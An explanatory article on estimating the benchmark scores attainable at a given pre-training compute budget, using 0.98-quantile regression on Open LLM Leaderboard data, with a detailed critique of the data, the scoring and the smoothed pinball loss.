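# Estimating attainable benchmark scores from training compute with quantile regression

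## The question: what score can a given training budget reach?

A capability boundary is a curve that relates the computation used to pre-train a language model to scores on a particular benchmark, or standard test. For each amount of computation, it gives a score near the top of those reached by finished models pre-trained with that amount. Researchers fit the curve to public evaluations of thousands of models using quantile regression, a statistical method that follows the upper (or lower) part of a cloud of points, where ordinary regression follows the middle. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposed these curves as a planning tool for people who train models.

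Suppose a developer has the budget for 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in the main training run of a new model. What score could the model reach on a mathematics test, or on a test of graduate-level science? The developer has to commit the money, which can be millions of dollars for a leading model, before anyone knows the answer.

### The budget

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its network, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training is any training after that. It can use worked examples of instructions and answers, people's preferences between rival answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a grader accepts. Nearly every model in use has been post-trained. Anyone can download an open base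 model and train it further, so one base model can have hundreds of post-trained versions.

The budget in question is pre-training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that go into the base model. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Outsiders usually estimate the total from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, the network processes each token by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. The rule leaves out the extra work of relating each token to the earlier ones in its context, which Kaplan and colleagues judged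 a small share of the total for the models they studied.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, a little under the developer's budget. The full 10²⁴ FLOPs is enough to train a model of that size on about 21 trillion tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 trillion.

The rule is a reasonable approximation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the training compute of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. The rule gives 5.04 × 10²³, about an eighth less.

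Budgets differ by factors of thousands from one model to another, so it is easier to work with log-compute, z, the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute. Multiplying compute by ten adds 1 to z, and doubling it adds 0.30. The developer's budget is z = 24, and the 8-billion-parameter model has z = 23.86. The error for Gopher is only 0.06 on this scale.

Log-compute, z, covers only the training of the base model, so all models derived from the same base model share the same z, however much post-training they received.

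### The score

Zhang and colleagues fit most of their curves to six benchmarks. The six make up the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models for download. A score, for present purposes, is a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of items that a model gets right. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that introduced the new version, describes the tests:

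- IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about form, such as including a given keyword, and it ignores the quality of the content.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) collects 23 tasks that were difficult for earlier language models, among them multistep arithmetic, Boolean logic, sarcasm detection and working out which person a name refers to.
- MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a collection of high-school competition problems, and the answer has to come in an exact format.
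- GPQA asks questions in biology, physics, chemistry and similar fields that specialists wrote to be hard for laypeople and manageable for people with a doctorate in the subject.
- MuSR sets machine-generated puzzles of about a thousand words each (murder mysteries, questions about where an object is, team assignments) that require reasoning over a long text.
- MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and some reasoning with ten answer options per question, where the older MMLU had four.

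MMLU-Pro and GPQA depend heavily on knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in pre-training. IFEval tests instruction following, which models learn in post-training, and Hugging Face warns that its format favours chat and instruction-tuned models. The same training budget can therefore lead to quite different results on different benchmarks, so each benchmark gets its own curve.

### What scaling laws predict

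A developer with a training budget would naturally start with scaling laws, the formulas that relate the size of a training run to the quality of the model. These work well for pre-training loss, the quantity they were made for. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.

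Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on one collection of web text. When they split each compute budget well between model size and data, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%.

Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to make that split. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss as

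L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the penalty for a finite model, and the D term is the penalty for a finite number of training tokens. Minimising L while holding 6ND equal to the compute budget gives the best model size and number of tokens. They concluded that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens.

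Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. The result supported their formula and showed that compute alone does not determine a base model's score.

The formulas leave larger gaps in answering the developer's question. They predict loss, but the developer wants a benchmark score. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) starts from this gap between validation loss (the loss on text held out of training) and what a model can do on downstream tasks. The formulas' constants also depend on the training recipe, and a public leaderboard includes models from many laboratories with many recipes. For example, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work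 of Hoffmann and colleagues, cites a later finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with better data.

The formulas also leave out post-training. They predict the loss of base models, so they can't account for how further training raises or lowers a benchmark score. When Hugging Face opened the new leaderboard, Meta's base model Llama-3-70B scored 19.67 on GPQA, on a scale where random guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 100. Meta's instruction tuning lowered the score to 4.92, with the same pre-training compute. Hugging Face also noticed that chat versions sometimes did considerably worse than their base models on MATH, apparently because they had become too wordy. In other cases, post-training raises a score a great deal.

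### Mean, maximum and high quantile

If models with equal compute get different scores, then a budget corresponds to a whole distribution of scores, and the developer has to decide which feature of it to ask about. Suppose that fifty post-trained models all rest on base models with 10²⁴ FLOPs. On some benchmark thirty of them score 0.35, fifteen score 0.45, four score 0.55 and one scores 0.90. (The numbers are invented.)

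The mean score of 0.41 describes a typical effort and includes hobby projects, failed experiments and models built for other tasks. A developer who intends to train a model well for this task learns little from it.

The maximum is 0.90, and it comes from one model. Real leaderboards contain such cases. Zhang and colleagues point to Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models made from the same small base reached 0.36 and 0.08. They do not try to establish the cause, but they observe that several groups usually reproduce a method that really works, while an isolated high score may come from leaked test questions or from tuning to one benchmark.

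A quantile lies between these two statistics. The 0.98-quantile is the score that 98% of the models do not exceed. In the example, 49 of the 50 models (98%) score 0.55 or less, so the 0.98-quantile is 0.55. The table shows how changing the set of models affects the three statistics.

| Set of models | Mean | Maximum | 0.98-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original fifty | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Without the model at 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
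| With 200 more models at 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Without the thirty weakest | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The quantile's main attraction is that removing the one freak model leaves it unchanged, while the maximum falls by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues add that the maximum tends to rise with the number of models. If every model had a 1% chance of a freak score above 0.80, ten models would produce at least one such score about 10% of the time, and 200 models about 87% of the time. Budgets with more models would therefore tend to look better, even if the compute itself made no difference.

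Zhang and colleagues also list how aggressively developers prune their weak runs among the accidents that distort a maximum. On this point, however, the maximum seems to be the better measure. Withholding weak models raises the quantile but leaves the best score unchanged, as the last row shows, while adding many careless submissions lowers the quantile. Zhang and colleagues do concede that the boundary describes the models people chose to report, and that selection could shift it. The last row also shows that with fewer than fifty models the 0.98-quantile is the maximum, so the method needs plenty of data.

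A quantile becomes conditional when it refers only to models with a given value of something else, here log-compute. Write Z for a model's log-compute and Y for its score on one benchmark. The conditional quantile at level τ is the value q(z) for which

Pr(Y ≤ q(z) | Z = z) = τ

A capability boundary is an estimate of q(z) for every z in the range of the data, with τ close to 1. Zhang and colleagues set τ at 0.98 and fit one smooth curve across all budgets, because few budgets have enough models to sort and count as in the example. They fit it with the pinball loss, an error measure that penalises the curve much more for passing below a model's score than for passing above it.

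Anyone can check a boundary defined this way, which is a practical advantage over a curve through the maxima. If the boundary is right, about 2% of models in any range of compute should lie above it. If 6% of next year's models do, the boundary is out of date.

The developer may not reach the curve, because a model drawn at random from the population would score above it only about one time in fifty. Calling the score "attainable" assumes that a competent team can place its own model among the best few per cent.

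### Prescriptive scaling

Hanlin Zhang and Sham Kakade of Harvard University and Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford University proposed this approach in February 2026. They later presented the paper at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. Zhang and colleagues added its application to post-trained models at scale, with compute on the horizontal axis, and a test of whether curves fitted to older models hold for newer ones.

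They call the wider aim "prescriptive scaling". Formally, the goal is to use a given budget of FLOPs to train a model from scratch, through to the end of post-training, so that it shows a chosen behaviour at a chosen level of performance. For simplicity, they use benchmark scores to represent behaviours. Unlike laws that describe how loss falls as training runs grow, prescriptive scaling should let a developer read off what a budget can achieve, or roughly what budget a target score requires.

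The curves cover only part of this ambitious definition, since they do not show which data to use or how to post-train. The lay summary of *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* makes the more modest claim of a map of the best performance reliably achievable at a given compute budget for each task. Zhang and colleagues treat compute as a convenient design coordinate because developers control it directly and report it more consistently than other resources. They do not claim that it is the only factor that affects scores. Each curve is conditional on the post-training methods, data practices and evaluation rules of the period that produced the models. If a new training method raised scores at every budget, the old curve would be too low, and they propose refitting it.

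## The models, scores and compute figures behind the curves

To fit a boundary or check an old one, a researcher needs three facts about each model: its benchmark scores, the compute used to train its base model, and its release date. Zhang and colleagues took most of this data from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face opened in June 2024 and has since archived.

The released table has 4,576 rows, each recording one evaluation of one model. Only 3,663 rows include the parameter and token counts required for the 6ND rule. These totals come from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, an anonymous recalculation of the main results (the reanalysis). The other 913 rows, a fifth of the table, are excluded, so the curves omit models whose developers don't disclose token counts, and those models may score differently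 from the rest.

### Four periods and 26 base models

Zhang and colleagues sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, so that they could fit a curve to one period and test it on the next. The first runs from mid-2022 to June 2024, and the others are the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They also counted the models built on each base, leaving out counts below ten. These are the nine most popular bases:

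| Base model | To June 2024 | July–Sept 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–March 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 167 | 113 | 156 | 197 | 633 |
| Mistral-7B | 132 | 63 | 44 | 49 | 288 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | – | 84 | 185 | 269 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23 | 12 | 58 | 133 | 226 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 89 | 65 | 50 | 204 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | – | – | 57 | 109 | 166 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 14 | 53 | 70 | 137 |
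| Gemma-2-9B | – | 27 | 65 | 21 | 113 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | 25 | 80 | 105 |
| All 26 bases counted | 436 | 357 | 786 | 1,115 | 2,694 |

Llama models come from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and Gemma from Google. The number before the B is the parameter count in billions.

Nearly a quarter of the 2,694 models (633) are derivatives of Llama-3-8B. Every derivative has the same compute value as its base model, so the 2,694 models occupy at most 26 points on the compute axis. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts all 633 derivatives at z = 23.86.

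A tall column of points is good evidence of what people can get out of one base model. But estimating the slope of the curve requires comparing columns, and there are few of them. The columns also differ in more than compute: Meta and Alibaba used different training data, and all derivatives of a base inherit any advantage it has. For estimating the slope, the data are closer to a few dozen observations than to several thousand.

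Many columns also contain few models. Only 20 of the 54 counted combinations of base and period have at least fifty models, the number at which a 0.98-quantile starts to differ from the maximum. Fitting one smooth curve gets around this by pooling neighbouring columns, but how well this works depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Compute in the usable rows ranges from about 10^20.4 to 10²⁵ FLOPs. The reanalysis describes the data near 10²⁴ as sparse, which seems too pessimistic. Llama-3-8B is just below that budget, and Qwen2.5-14B is just above it, at about 1.5 × 10²⁴, based on the 18 trillion training tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5. Data are much sparser for the largest models, since the four base models with 70 or 72 billion parameters have only 102 derivatives in the count.

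### Proteus-2k

The leaderboard was retired on 13 March 2025 and had never listed every open model, so Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more with the same pipeline and released the results as Proteus-2k. These models date from April 2024 to March 2026, and all are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Proteus-2k is mainly used to test the curves on models that the leaderboard missed.

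The researchers chose the models with the most "likes" on Hugging Face among those that the testing software could run. They added recent releases from well-known laboratories by hand, such as OLMo-3 from Allen AI and the Nemotron models from NVIDIA. Proteus-2k also includes newer families such as Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS. A separate 565-row file on Hugging Face lists the models whose base models never appeared on the leaderboard.

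The published breakdown of Proteus-2k by base family adds up to 1,346 models, little more than half of the stated total, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the gap. The two collections were also selected differently, one by popularity and the other by submission to a leaderboard, so a difference between them need not be an effect of time.

They use two further sources for side analyses: the first version of the leaderboard, and public evaluations of leading models, many of them closed.

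### Who submits models

Any user could submit a model to the leaderboard. Hugging Face's *How to submit models on the Open LLM Leaderboard* requires that the model be public and load with the company's standard software. Hugging Face ran the tests on its own computers, so the table never included scores reported by developers. According to its *FAQ*, the company excluded closed models partly because it couldn't rerun them under uniform conditions.

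The tests used spare time on a research cluster, and some users submitted many variants at once, so Hugging Face let the community vote on which models to run first. The sample therefore consists of models that someone wanted ranked and, when the queue was long, that other people wanted ranked too.

Many entries were experiments. Some were merges, which combine the parameters of existing models without further training. Hugging Face had seen highly ranked models on the first leaderboard that were produced by more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning and merging. Its *FAQ* warns that merges can get better test results that do not always carry over to real situations.

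The same model can also appear several times, in different saved versions or at different numerical precisions. Users can flag a model that was trained on the test questions or copies another model without credit. The only filter described in the reanalysis is for missing token and parameter counts, so the 3,663 rows may well include duplicates and flagged models.

All this could bias the boundary in either direction. People who submit many variants to a public ranking will tend to push up the top scores, partly by tuning to the tests. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary would lie above their estimate if some underrepresented model family or training recipe did consistently better at the same compute. They describe the curves as a conservative map for decisions. "Conservative" seems too generous, because their argument accounts for the missing good models but not for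 the inflated scores.

### What the compute figure leaves out

The compute figure omits post-training, but this hardly matters for most derivatives. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, one fifteen-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train Llama-3-8B. Raising z by 0.1 would take nearly four trillion more tokens. The omission matters more when a developer continues pre-training on a large new body of text, which Hugging Face treats as a separate category of model. It can also matter for long runs of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at each problem.

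A bigger gap is the compute spent on a teacher, a stronger model whose outputs are used to train a weaker one. Google trained Gemma-2-9B with a teacher, and Microsoft trained Phi-4, another base model in the sample, on a large share of synthetic text. Training a 70-billion-parameter teacher on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, almost nine times as much as training an 8-billion-parameter student on the same number of tokens, and the student's z would include none of it. Small amounts of training compute therefore appear to produce higher scores than they would alone. Developers can still plan by the curve if they have a strong teacher, but without one their models may fall short of it.

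The figure also excludes the compute a model uses when answering. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a problem takes a model about a hundred times as much compute as writing 100.

The recorded counts can also be wrong. Mistakes are easy to make with mixture-of-experts models, because they use only part of their parameters for each token. If a model uses a quarter of its parameters and the table lists them all, the 6ND rule gives four times the true compute, an error of 0.60 in z. Such errors don't average out over thousands of rows, because all derivatives inherit the figure for their base model. For example, mistakenly doubling the token count for Qwen2.5-14B would move 269 models to the right by 0.30.

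### How the software scores each benchmark

Hugging Face ran all six benchmarks with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations* classifies BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro as multiple-choice tasks, and IFEval and MATH Level 5 as generative tasks. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* gives the settings.

| Benchmark | What the harness does | Measure | Worked examples in the prompt | Options per question | Score from guessing |
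|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Grades generated text | Strict accuracy | 0 | – | 0 |
| MATH Level 5 | Grades generated text | Exact match | 4 | – | 0 |
| BBH | Compares probabilities of options | Normalised accuracy | 3 | 2 to 19 | about 0.29 |
| GPQA | Compares probabilities of options | Normalised accuracy | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| MuSR | Compares probabilities of options | Normalised accuracy | 0 | 2, 3 or 5 | about 0.34 |
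| MMLU-Pro | Compares probabilities of options | Accuracy | 5 | 10 | 0.10 |

(The guessing scores for BBH and MuSR are averages that give each subtask equal weight.)

In a multiple-choice task, the harness puts each answer option after the question in turn and computes the probability that the model assigns to the option's text. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. A long option has more tokens and so tends to get a lower probability. "Normalised accuracy" corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of each option's probability by the option's length before comparing options. MMLU-Pro uses the probabilities without this correction.

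In the generative tasks, the model writes a response and a program grades it. IFEval has around 500 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words. Hugging Face lists two measures for it, one scored by individual instruction and one by whole prompt. For MATH Level 5, the harness extracts the final answer from the model's text and uses algebra software to check whether it is equivalent to the correct one. A model that solves the problem but puts the answer in the wrong format can lose the point.

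Four of the six scores therefore measure how well a model picks an answer without writing out any reasoning. The BBH paper, which EleutherAI quotes, found that prompting without written reasoning substantially underestimates what models can do. When Codex reasoned in writing, it beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. On the leaderboard, a model trained to reason at length can use that skill only on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

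The word "normalised" has a second meaning on the leaderboard. It also describes the 0-to-100 scale on which Hugging Face displays scores by default:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

The boundaries use raw scores, according to the reanalysis's page *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy on MATH*. Raw and normalised scores differ greatly on GPQA. Llama-3-70B has a normalised score of 19.67 and a raw score of about 0.40, while its instruction-tuned version has a normalised score of 4.92 and a raw score of about 0.29. In a copy of the full leaderboard table on Hugging Face, raw scores range only from 0.21 to 0.47 on GPQA but from 0 to 0.90 on IFEval, so an error of 0.02 in a boundary is much more serious on GPQA than on IFEval.

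Chance can raise a high quantile of scores above the models' true accuracy. The main GPQA set has 448 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 0.35 would have a standard error of about 0.02 on it. If many models had this accuracy and their sampling errors were independent, the 0.98-quantile of their scores would be almost 0.05 above it. The real effect is probably smaller, because derivatives of the same base model answer the same questions and share many of their mistakes, but some of it will remain.

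Submitters could also choose whether Hugging Face applied a chat template during testing. This is the formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the model. The option switched on automatically for chat models. A poor choice could lower a score for reasons unrelated to compute or training.

### The reanalysis

The reanalysis lists no author and no university or company affiliation, only the account name "procreations" in its web address. Its value therefore depends on whether other people can repeat the work. It comes with instructions for running the full calculation, which takes about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor.

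The reproduction covers six claims from the main study: the fitting settings, the comparison of curve shapes, the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOPs, the changes between periods, the method for estimating a boundary with fewer resources, and a test for leaked mathematics questions. The anonymous author rewrote the estimator from the published equations and reran the original code. The rewritten estimator's six attainable scores match the published values to within 0.0005. The verdict on every claim is "reproduced".

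The reanalysis is good evidence that the published curves follow from the published tables. It can't show that the tables are right, because its anonymous author trained and evaluated no language models and used the same scores and compute figures as Zhang and colleagues. Its *Executive summary* acknowledges this, and adds that the tests over time rest on only three pairs of periods. A wrong token count for a popular base model, or a batch of contaminated scores, would have gone into both sets of calculations without making them disagree.

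## How the pinball loss places the curve near the top of the data

Zhang and colleagues fit a boundary by searching for the curve with the smallest total pinball loss over all the models in a table.

### An uneven error

Write r for a model's residual, which is its score minus the height of the curve at its log-compute. A model above the curve has a positive residual and a model below it has a negative one. The pinball loss at quantile level τ is

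ρ(r) = max(τr, (τ − 1)r)

At τ = 0.98, a model 0.10 above the curve adds 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 to the total loss. A model 0.10 below adds 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, so a model above the curve counts 49 times as much as one the same distance below. The graph of the loss is two straight lines, one steep and one almost flat, that meet at r = 0.

Suppose 100 models share the same compute, so the curve reduces to a single number c. Sixty of them score 0.35, thirty score 0.45, nine score 0.55 and one scores 0.90. (These numbers are also invented.) The table gives the total loss for several values of c.

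| c | Models above c | Loss from models above | Loss from models below | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 | 3.283 | 0.060 | 3.343 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 1.323 | 0.120 | 1.443 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.833 | 0.210 | 1.043 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.343 | 0.300 | 0.643 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.399 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The total pinball loss is smallest at 0.55, the 0.98-quantile, because 90% of the models score 0.45 or less and 99% score 0.55 or less. Squared error, the usual measure in regression, would be smallest at the mean of about 0.40, where the pinball loss is five times as large.

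The total loss is smallest when c is a quantile because of how the loss changes as c rises. If c rises by a tiny amount d, the loss grows by 0.02d for every model below c and shrinks by 0.98d for every model above it. Raising c therefore reduces the total as long as more than one model is above c for every 49 below. The increases and decreases balance when 2% of the models are above c. For a general τ, they balance when a share τ of the models is below c.

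This argument does not depend on the size of the residuals. If the top model had scored 0.60 or 0.99 instead of 0.90, the best c would still be 0.55. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, attributes the robustness of quantiles to this property. Scores above or below a quantile can change without affecting it, provided that none of them crosses it.

*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended the idea from a single number to a linear function of other variables. If a straight line is free to move up and down, the balancing argument applies to all the models at once, and about a share τ of them falls below the line. Koenker shows that with n observations and p adjustable numbers in the linear function, the share strictly below it can fall short of τ by at most p/n, as long as no more than p observations lie exactly on it. For 3,663 models and four adjustable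 numbers, that margin would be about 0.1 percentage points. It is only a guide here, because the curves of Zhang and colleagues aren't straight lines and many models have tied scores.

The balance holds for the line as a whole, but not necessarily at each budget. If the line is also free to tilt, the models above it have the same average log-compute as the models below, so those above can't all be at one end. There could still be too many above the line in the middle and too few at both ends if the true boundary bends in a way the fitted line can't.

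Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with artificial data in which most points lie below a known boundary and a few lie slightly above it. A curve fitted with squared error fell well short of the boundary at high compute, while one fitted with the pinball loss at τ = 0.98 followed it closely. Since they built the data around a boundary, the demonstration shows that fitting with the pinball loss can recover one, but not whether real scores have one.

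The choice of τ makes a large difference on the real data. The reanalysis refitted the curves at τ = 0.50, which gives the median. For MATH Level 5, *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy* reports that the median curve reaches only 0.21 at 10²⁴ FLOPs, compared with 0.539 for the 0.98-quantile curve. The drop is smaller on GPQA, from 0.42 to 0.31, where the scores are closer together.

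### Outliers and thin columns

Zhang and colleagues object that the maximum score depends on single models and on how many models there are. They also argue that developers rarely care about the best model anyone has made with a given budget, and usually want to know what a competitive team can reach without an unlimited number of parallel attempts. They report that high-quantile curves are also smoother and more stable than curves through the highest scores.

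Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the outlier that scores 0.83 on BBH against 0.36 for the next-best model from the same base, is a harder case for the quantile than they suggest. They count only 22 derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B in the last quarter of 2024 and 25 in the quarter after. In a column of 22 such models alone, raising c above 0.36 adds 21 × 0.02 = 0.42 per unit to the loss from the other models and subtracts 0.98 per unit from the outlier's loss. The total loss therefore keeps falling until c reaches 0.83, so the column's 0.98-quantile is the outlier's score.

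The same arithmetic explains why the 0.98-quantile starts to differ from the maximum at fifty models. With exactly fifty, raising c past the second-best score adds 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 to the loss per unit and removes the same amount, so every value between the second-best score and the best gives the same loss. Koenker notes that statisticians conventionally take the lowest of these values, which is the second-best score.

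The fit leaves Benchmaxx far above the boundary because raising the curve to reach it would increase the loss on models with larger budgets. The fitted curve is smooth and can't fall as compute increases, so if it passed through 0.83 at the budget of Llama-3.2-1B, it would be at least that high at every larger budget. Lifting the curve from 0.36 to 0.83 would reduce the outlier's loss by 0.98 × 0.47 = 0.46. But the BBH boundary is only about 0.70 near the budget of Llama-3-8B, which has 633 derivatives. Raising the boundary to 0.83 there would add about 633 × 0.02 × 0.13 = 1.6 to the loss if the derivatives were all below the curve, and many other models also have larger budgets than Llama-3.2-1B.

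This protection is weaker at the largest budgets, where there are few models further right to keep the curve from rising. The four base models with 70 or 72 billion parameters have 102 counted derivatives, and a 0.98-quantile would leave about two of them (102 × 0.02) above the curve. Three abnormally high scores among them could be enough to raise the end of the curve, if its S-shape allowed it to rise there without rising elsewhere. Pooling also doesn't protect against a widespread problem. If 5% of the models at every budget had trained on the test questions, the 0.98-quantile would lie among their scores.

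The number of models that should lie above a curve also limits how precisely it can be placed. In the fit to all 3,663 models, about 73 should lie above the curve. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016), a survey of methods for very high and very low quantiles, notes that a sample quantile can be very inaccurate when fewer than one observation is expected beyond it. This applies to a column of fewer than fifty models. For regression, the survey recommends using the normal distribution to describe the error only when at least 30 observations per adjustable parameter are expected beyond the quantile. The S-shaped curve has four parameters, so the full fit has about 18 per parameter.

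Fits to a single period rest on much less data. In the smallest period, 2% of the counted models is 7, and in the largest it is 22, or two to six per parameter. The threshold may be stricter than necessary. *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions* (2019) cites a version that requires only 15 to 20 observations beyond the quantile when the predictor is continuous, and says the rule's own proposers called it conservative. But log-compute is not really continuous here, and because models share base models, there are fewer than 73 independent observations.

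Zhang and colleagues report their attainable scores to three decimals without error bars. Adding them would take care because the most familiar method, refitting the curve to random resamples of the data, is unreliable for extreme quantiles, according to *Extremal Quantile Regression*.

### Rounding off the corner

The corner at r = 0 causes trouble for gradient-based fitting software, which adjusts a curve step by step using the rate at which the loss changes. For the pinball loss, that rate is undefined at the corner, and the curvature is zero everywhere else. *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2020) explains that these properties keep gradient methods from being efficient. For straight lines, one can instead rewrite the problem as a linear program, but that doesn't carry over directly to an S-shaped curve.

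Zhang and colleagues therefore minimise a smooth version:

ℓ(r) = (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κr)) + (τ − 1)r

The logarithm is natural, and κ is the smoothing parameter. For a model well above the curve, the first term is almost equal to r, so the loss is close to τr. For a model well below it, the first term is almost zero, which leaves (τ − 1)r. The smooth loss differs most from the sharp one at r = 0, where it equals log(2)/κ instead of zero. At κ = 50 that is 0.0139. This equals the sharp loss for a model 0.69 below the curve, so the difference is larger than it looks on a graph.

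*High-Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2021) derives the same formula by averaging the sharp loss over random noise with a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails. The width of the noise, h, corresponds to 1/κ, or 0.02. Minimising the smooth loss is therefore equivalent to blurring every score with noise that has a standard deviation of about 0.036 and finding the 0.98-quantile of the blurred scores.

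Blurring spreads scores out, so it usually raises a high quantile. If every model at some budget scored exactly 0.35, the 0.98-quantile of the blurred scores would be 0.43.

The same effect appears in the condition for the minimum. The derivative of the smooth loss with respect to r is σ(κr) + τ − 1, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1. If the whole curve is free to shift up or down, the total loss is smallest where these derivatives add up to zero:

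average of σ(κr) over all models = 1 − τ = 0.02

The sharp loss requires 2% of the models to have a positive residual, counting each model as either one exceedance or none. The smooth loss instead counts each model as a fraction of an exceedance.

| Position of the model | Sharp loss | κ = 50 | κ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 below the curve | 0 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 below | 0 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
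| 0.02 below | 0 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| 0.02 above | 1 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 0.05 above | 1 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 above | 1 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

At κ = 50, a model 0.05 below the curve counts as 0.076 of an exceedance, so thirteen such models count about as much as one model far above the curve. The average can therefore reach 0.02 even when far fewer than 2% of the models are above the curve. Models slightly above the curve count as less than one exceedance, which has the opposite effect. But scores thin out towards the top, so there are normally more models just below a high quantile than just above it, and on balance this pushes the curve up.

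For the 100 invented models, the sharp loss puts c at 0.55. The smooth loss puts it at 0.59 with κ = 50 and at 0.56 with κ = 200. The nine models at 0.55 cause almost all of the shift.

*Smoothing quantile regressions* (2019) proves that this bias shrinks to zero as the sample grows, provided the blur also narrows. The bound derived by He and colleagues for the error of a smoothed fit is the sum of two terms. One falls as observations accumulate. The other is proportional to h² and doesn't depend on the number of observations, which is why they recommend adapting h to the sample size and the number of variables. Zhang and colleagues keep κ at 50 for every period and benchmark, so more data alone would not remove the bias. The blur is also as wide for GPQA as for IFEval, even though GPQA scores span a much narrower range.

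With an S-shaped curve, the total loss can have several low points, and the fitting program may stop at the wrong one. The released code begins with an easier problem, at τ = 0.90 and κ = 10, and reaches the final settings in three stages. Zhang and colleagues don't mention these stages when they present the estimator. The stages seem harmless, since fitting directly at the final settings in the reanalysis gave the same six scores at 10²⁴ FLOPs to four decimals.

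### How much the smoothing matters

If the fitted boundaries were exact 0.98-quantiles, 98% of the models used in the fit would lie at or below them. The actual share is 99.4% on average, according to the reanalysis's page *Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression*, so about 22 of the 3,663 models lie above a typical curve instead of 73. Smoothing would cause an error in this direction, and the 1.4-point error is more than ten times the 0.1 points that would be normal for a linear fit without smoothing. Smoothing is probably the main cause, but the calculation doesn't separate its effect from that of other features of the fit, such as the rule that the curve can't go below zero.

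On these figures, the label "0.98" is misleading for the published curves, because a model drawn at random from the data has about one chance in 170 of beating the curve, rather than the one in fifty that the label implies. The curve is closer to the maximum than intended, so it loses some of the robustness that motivated using a quantile. Tests on later models are also somewhat lenient, because scores can rise a little before more than 2% of those models exceed an old curve.

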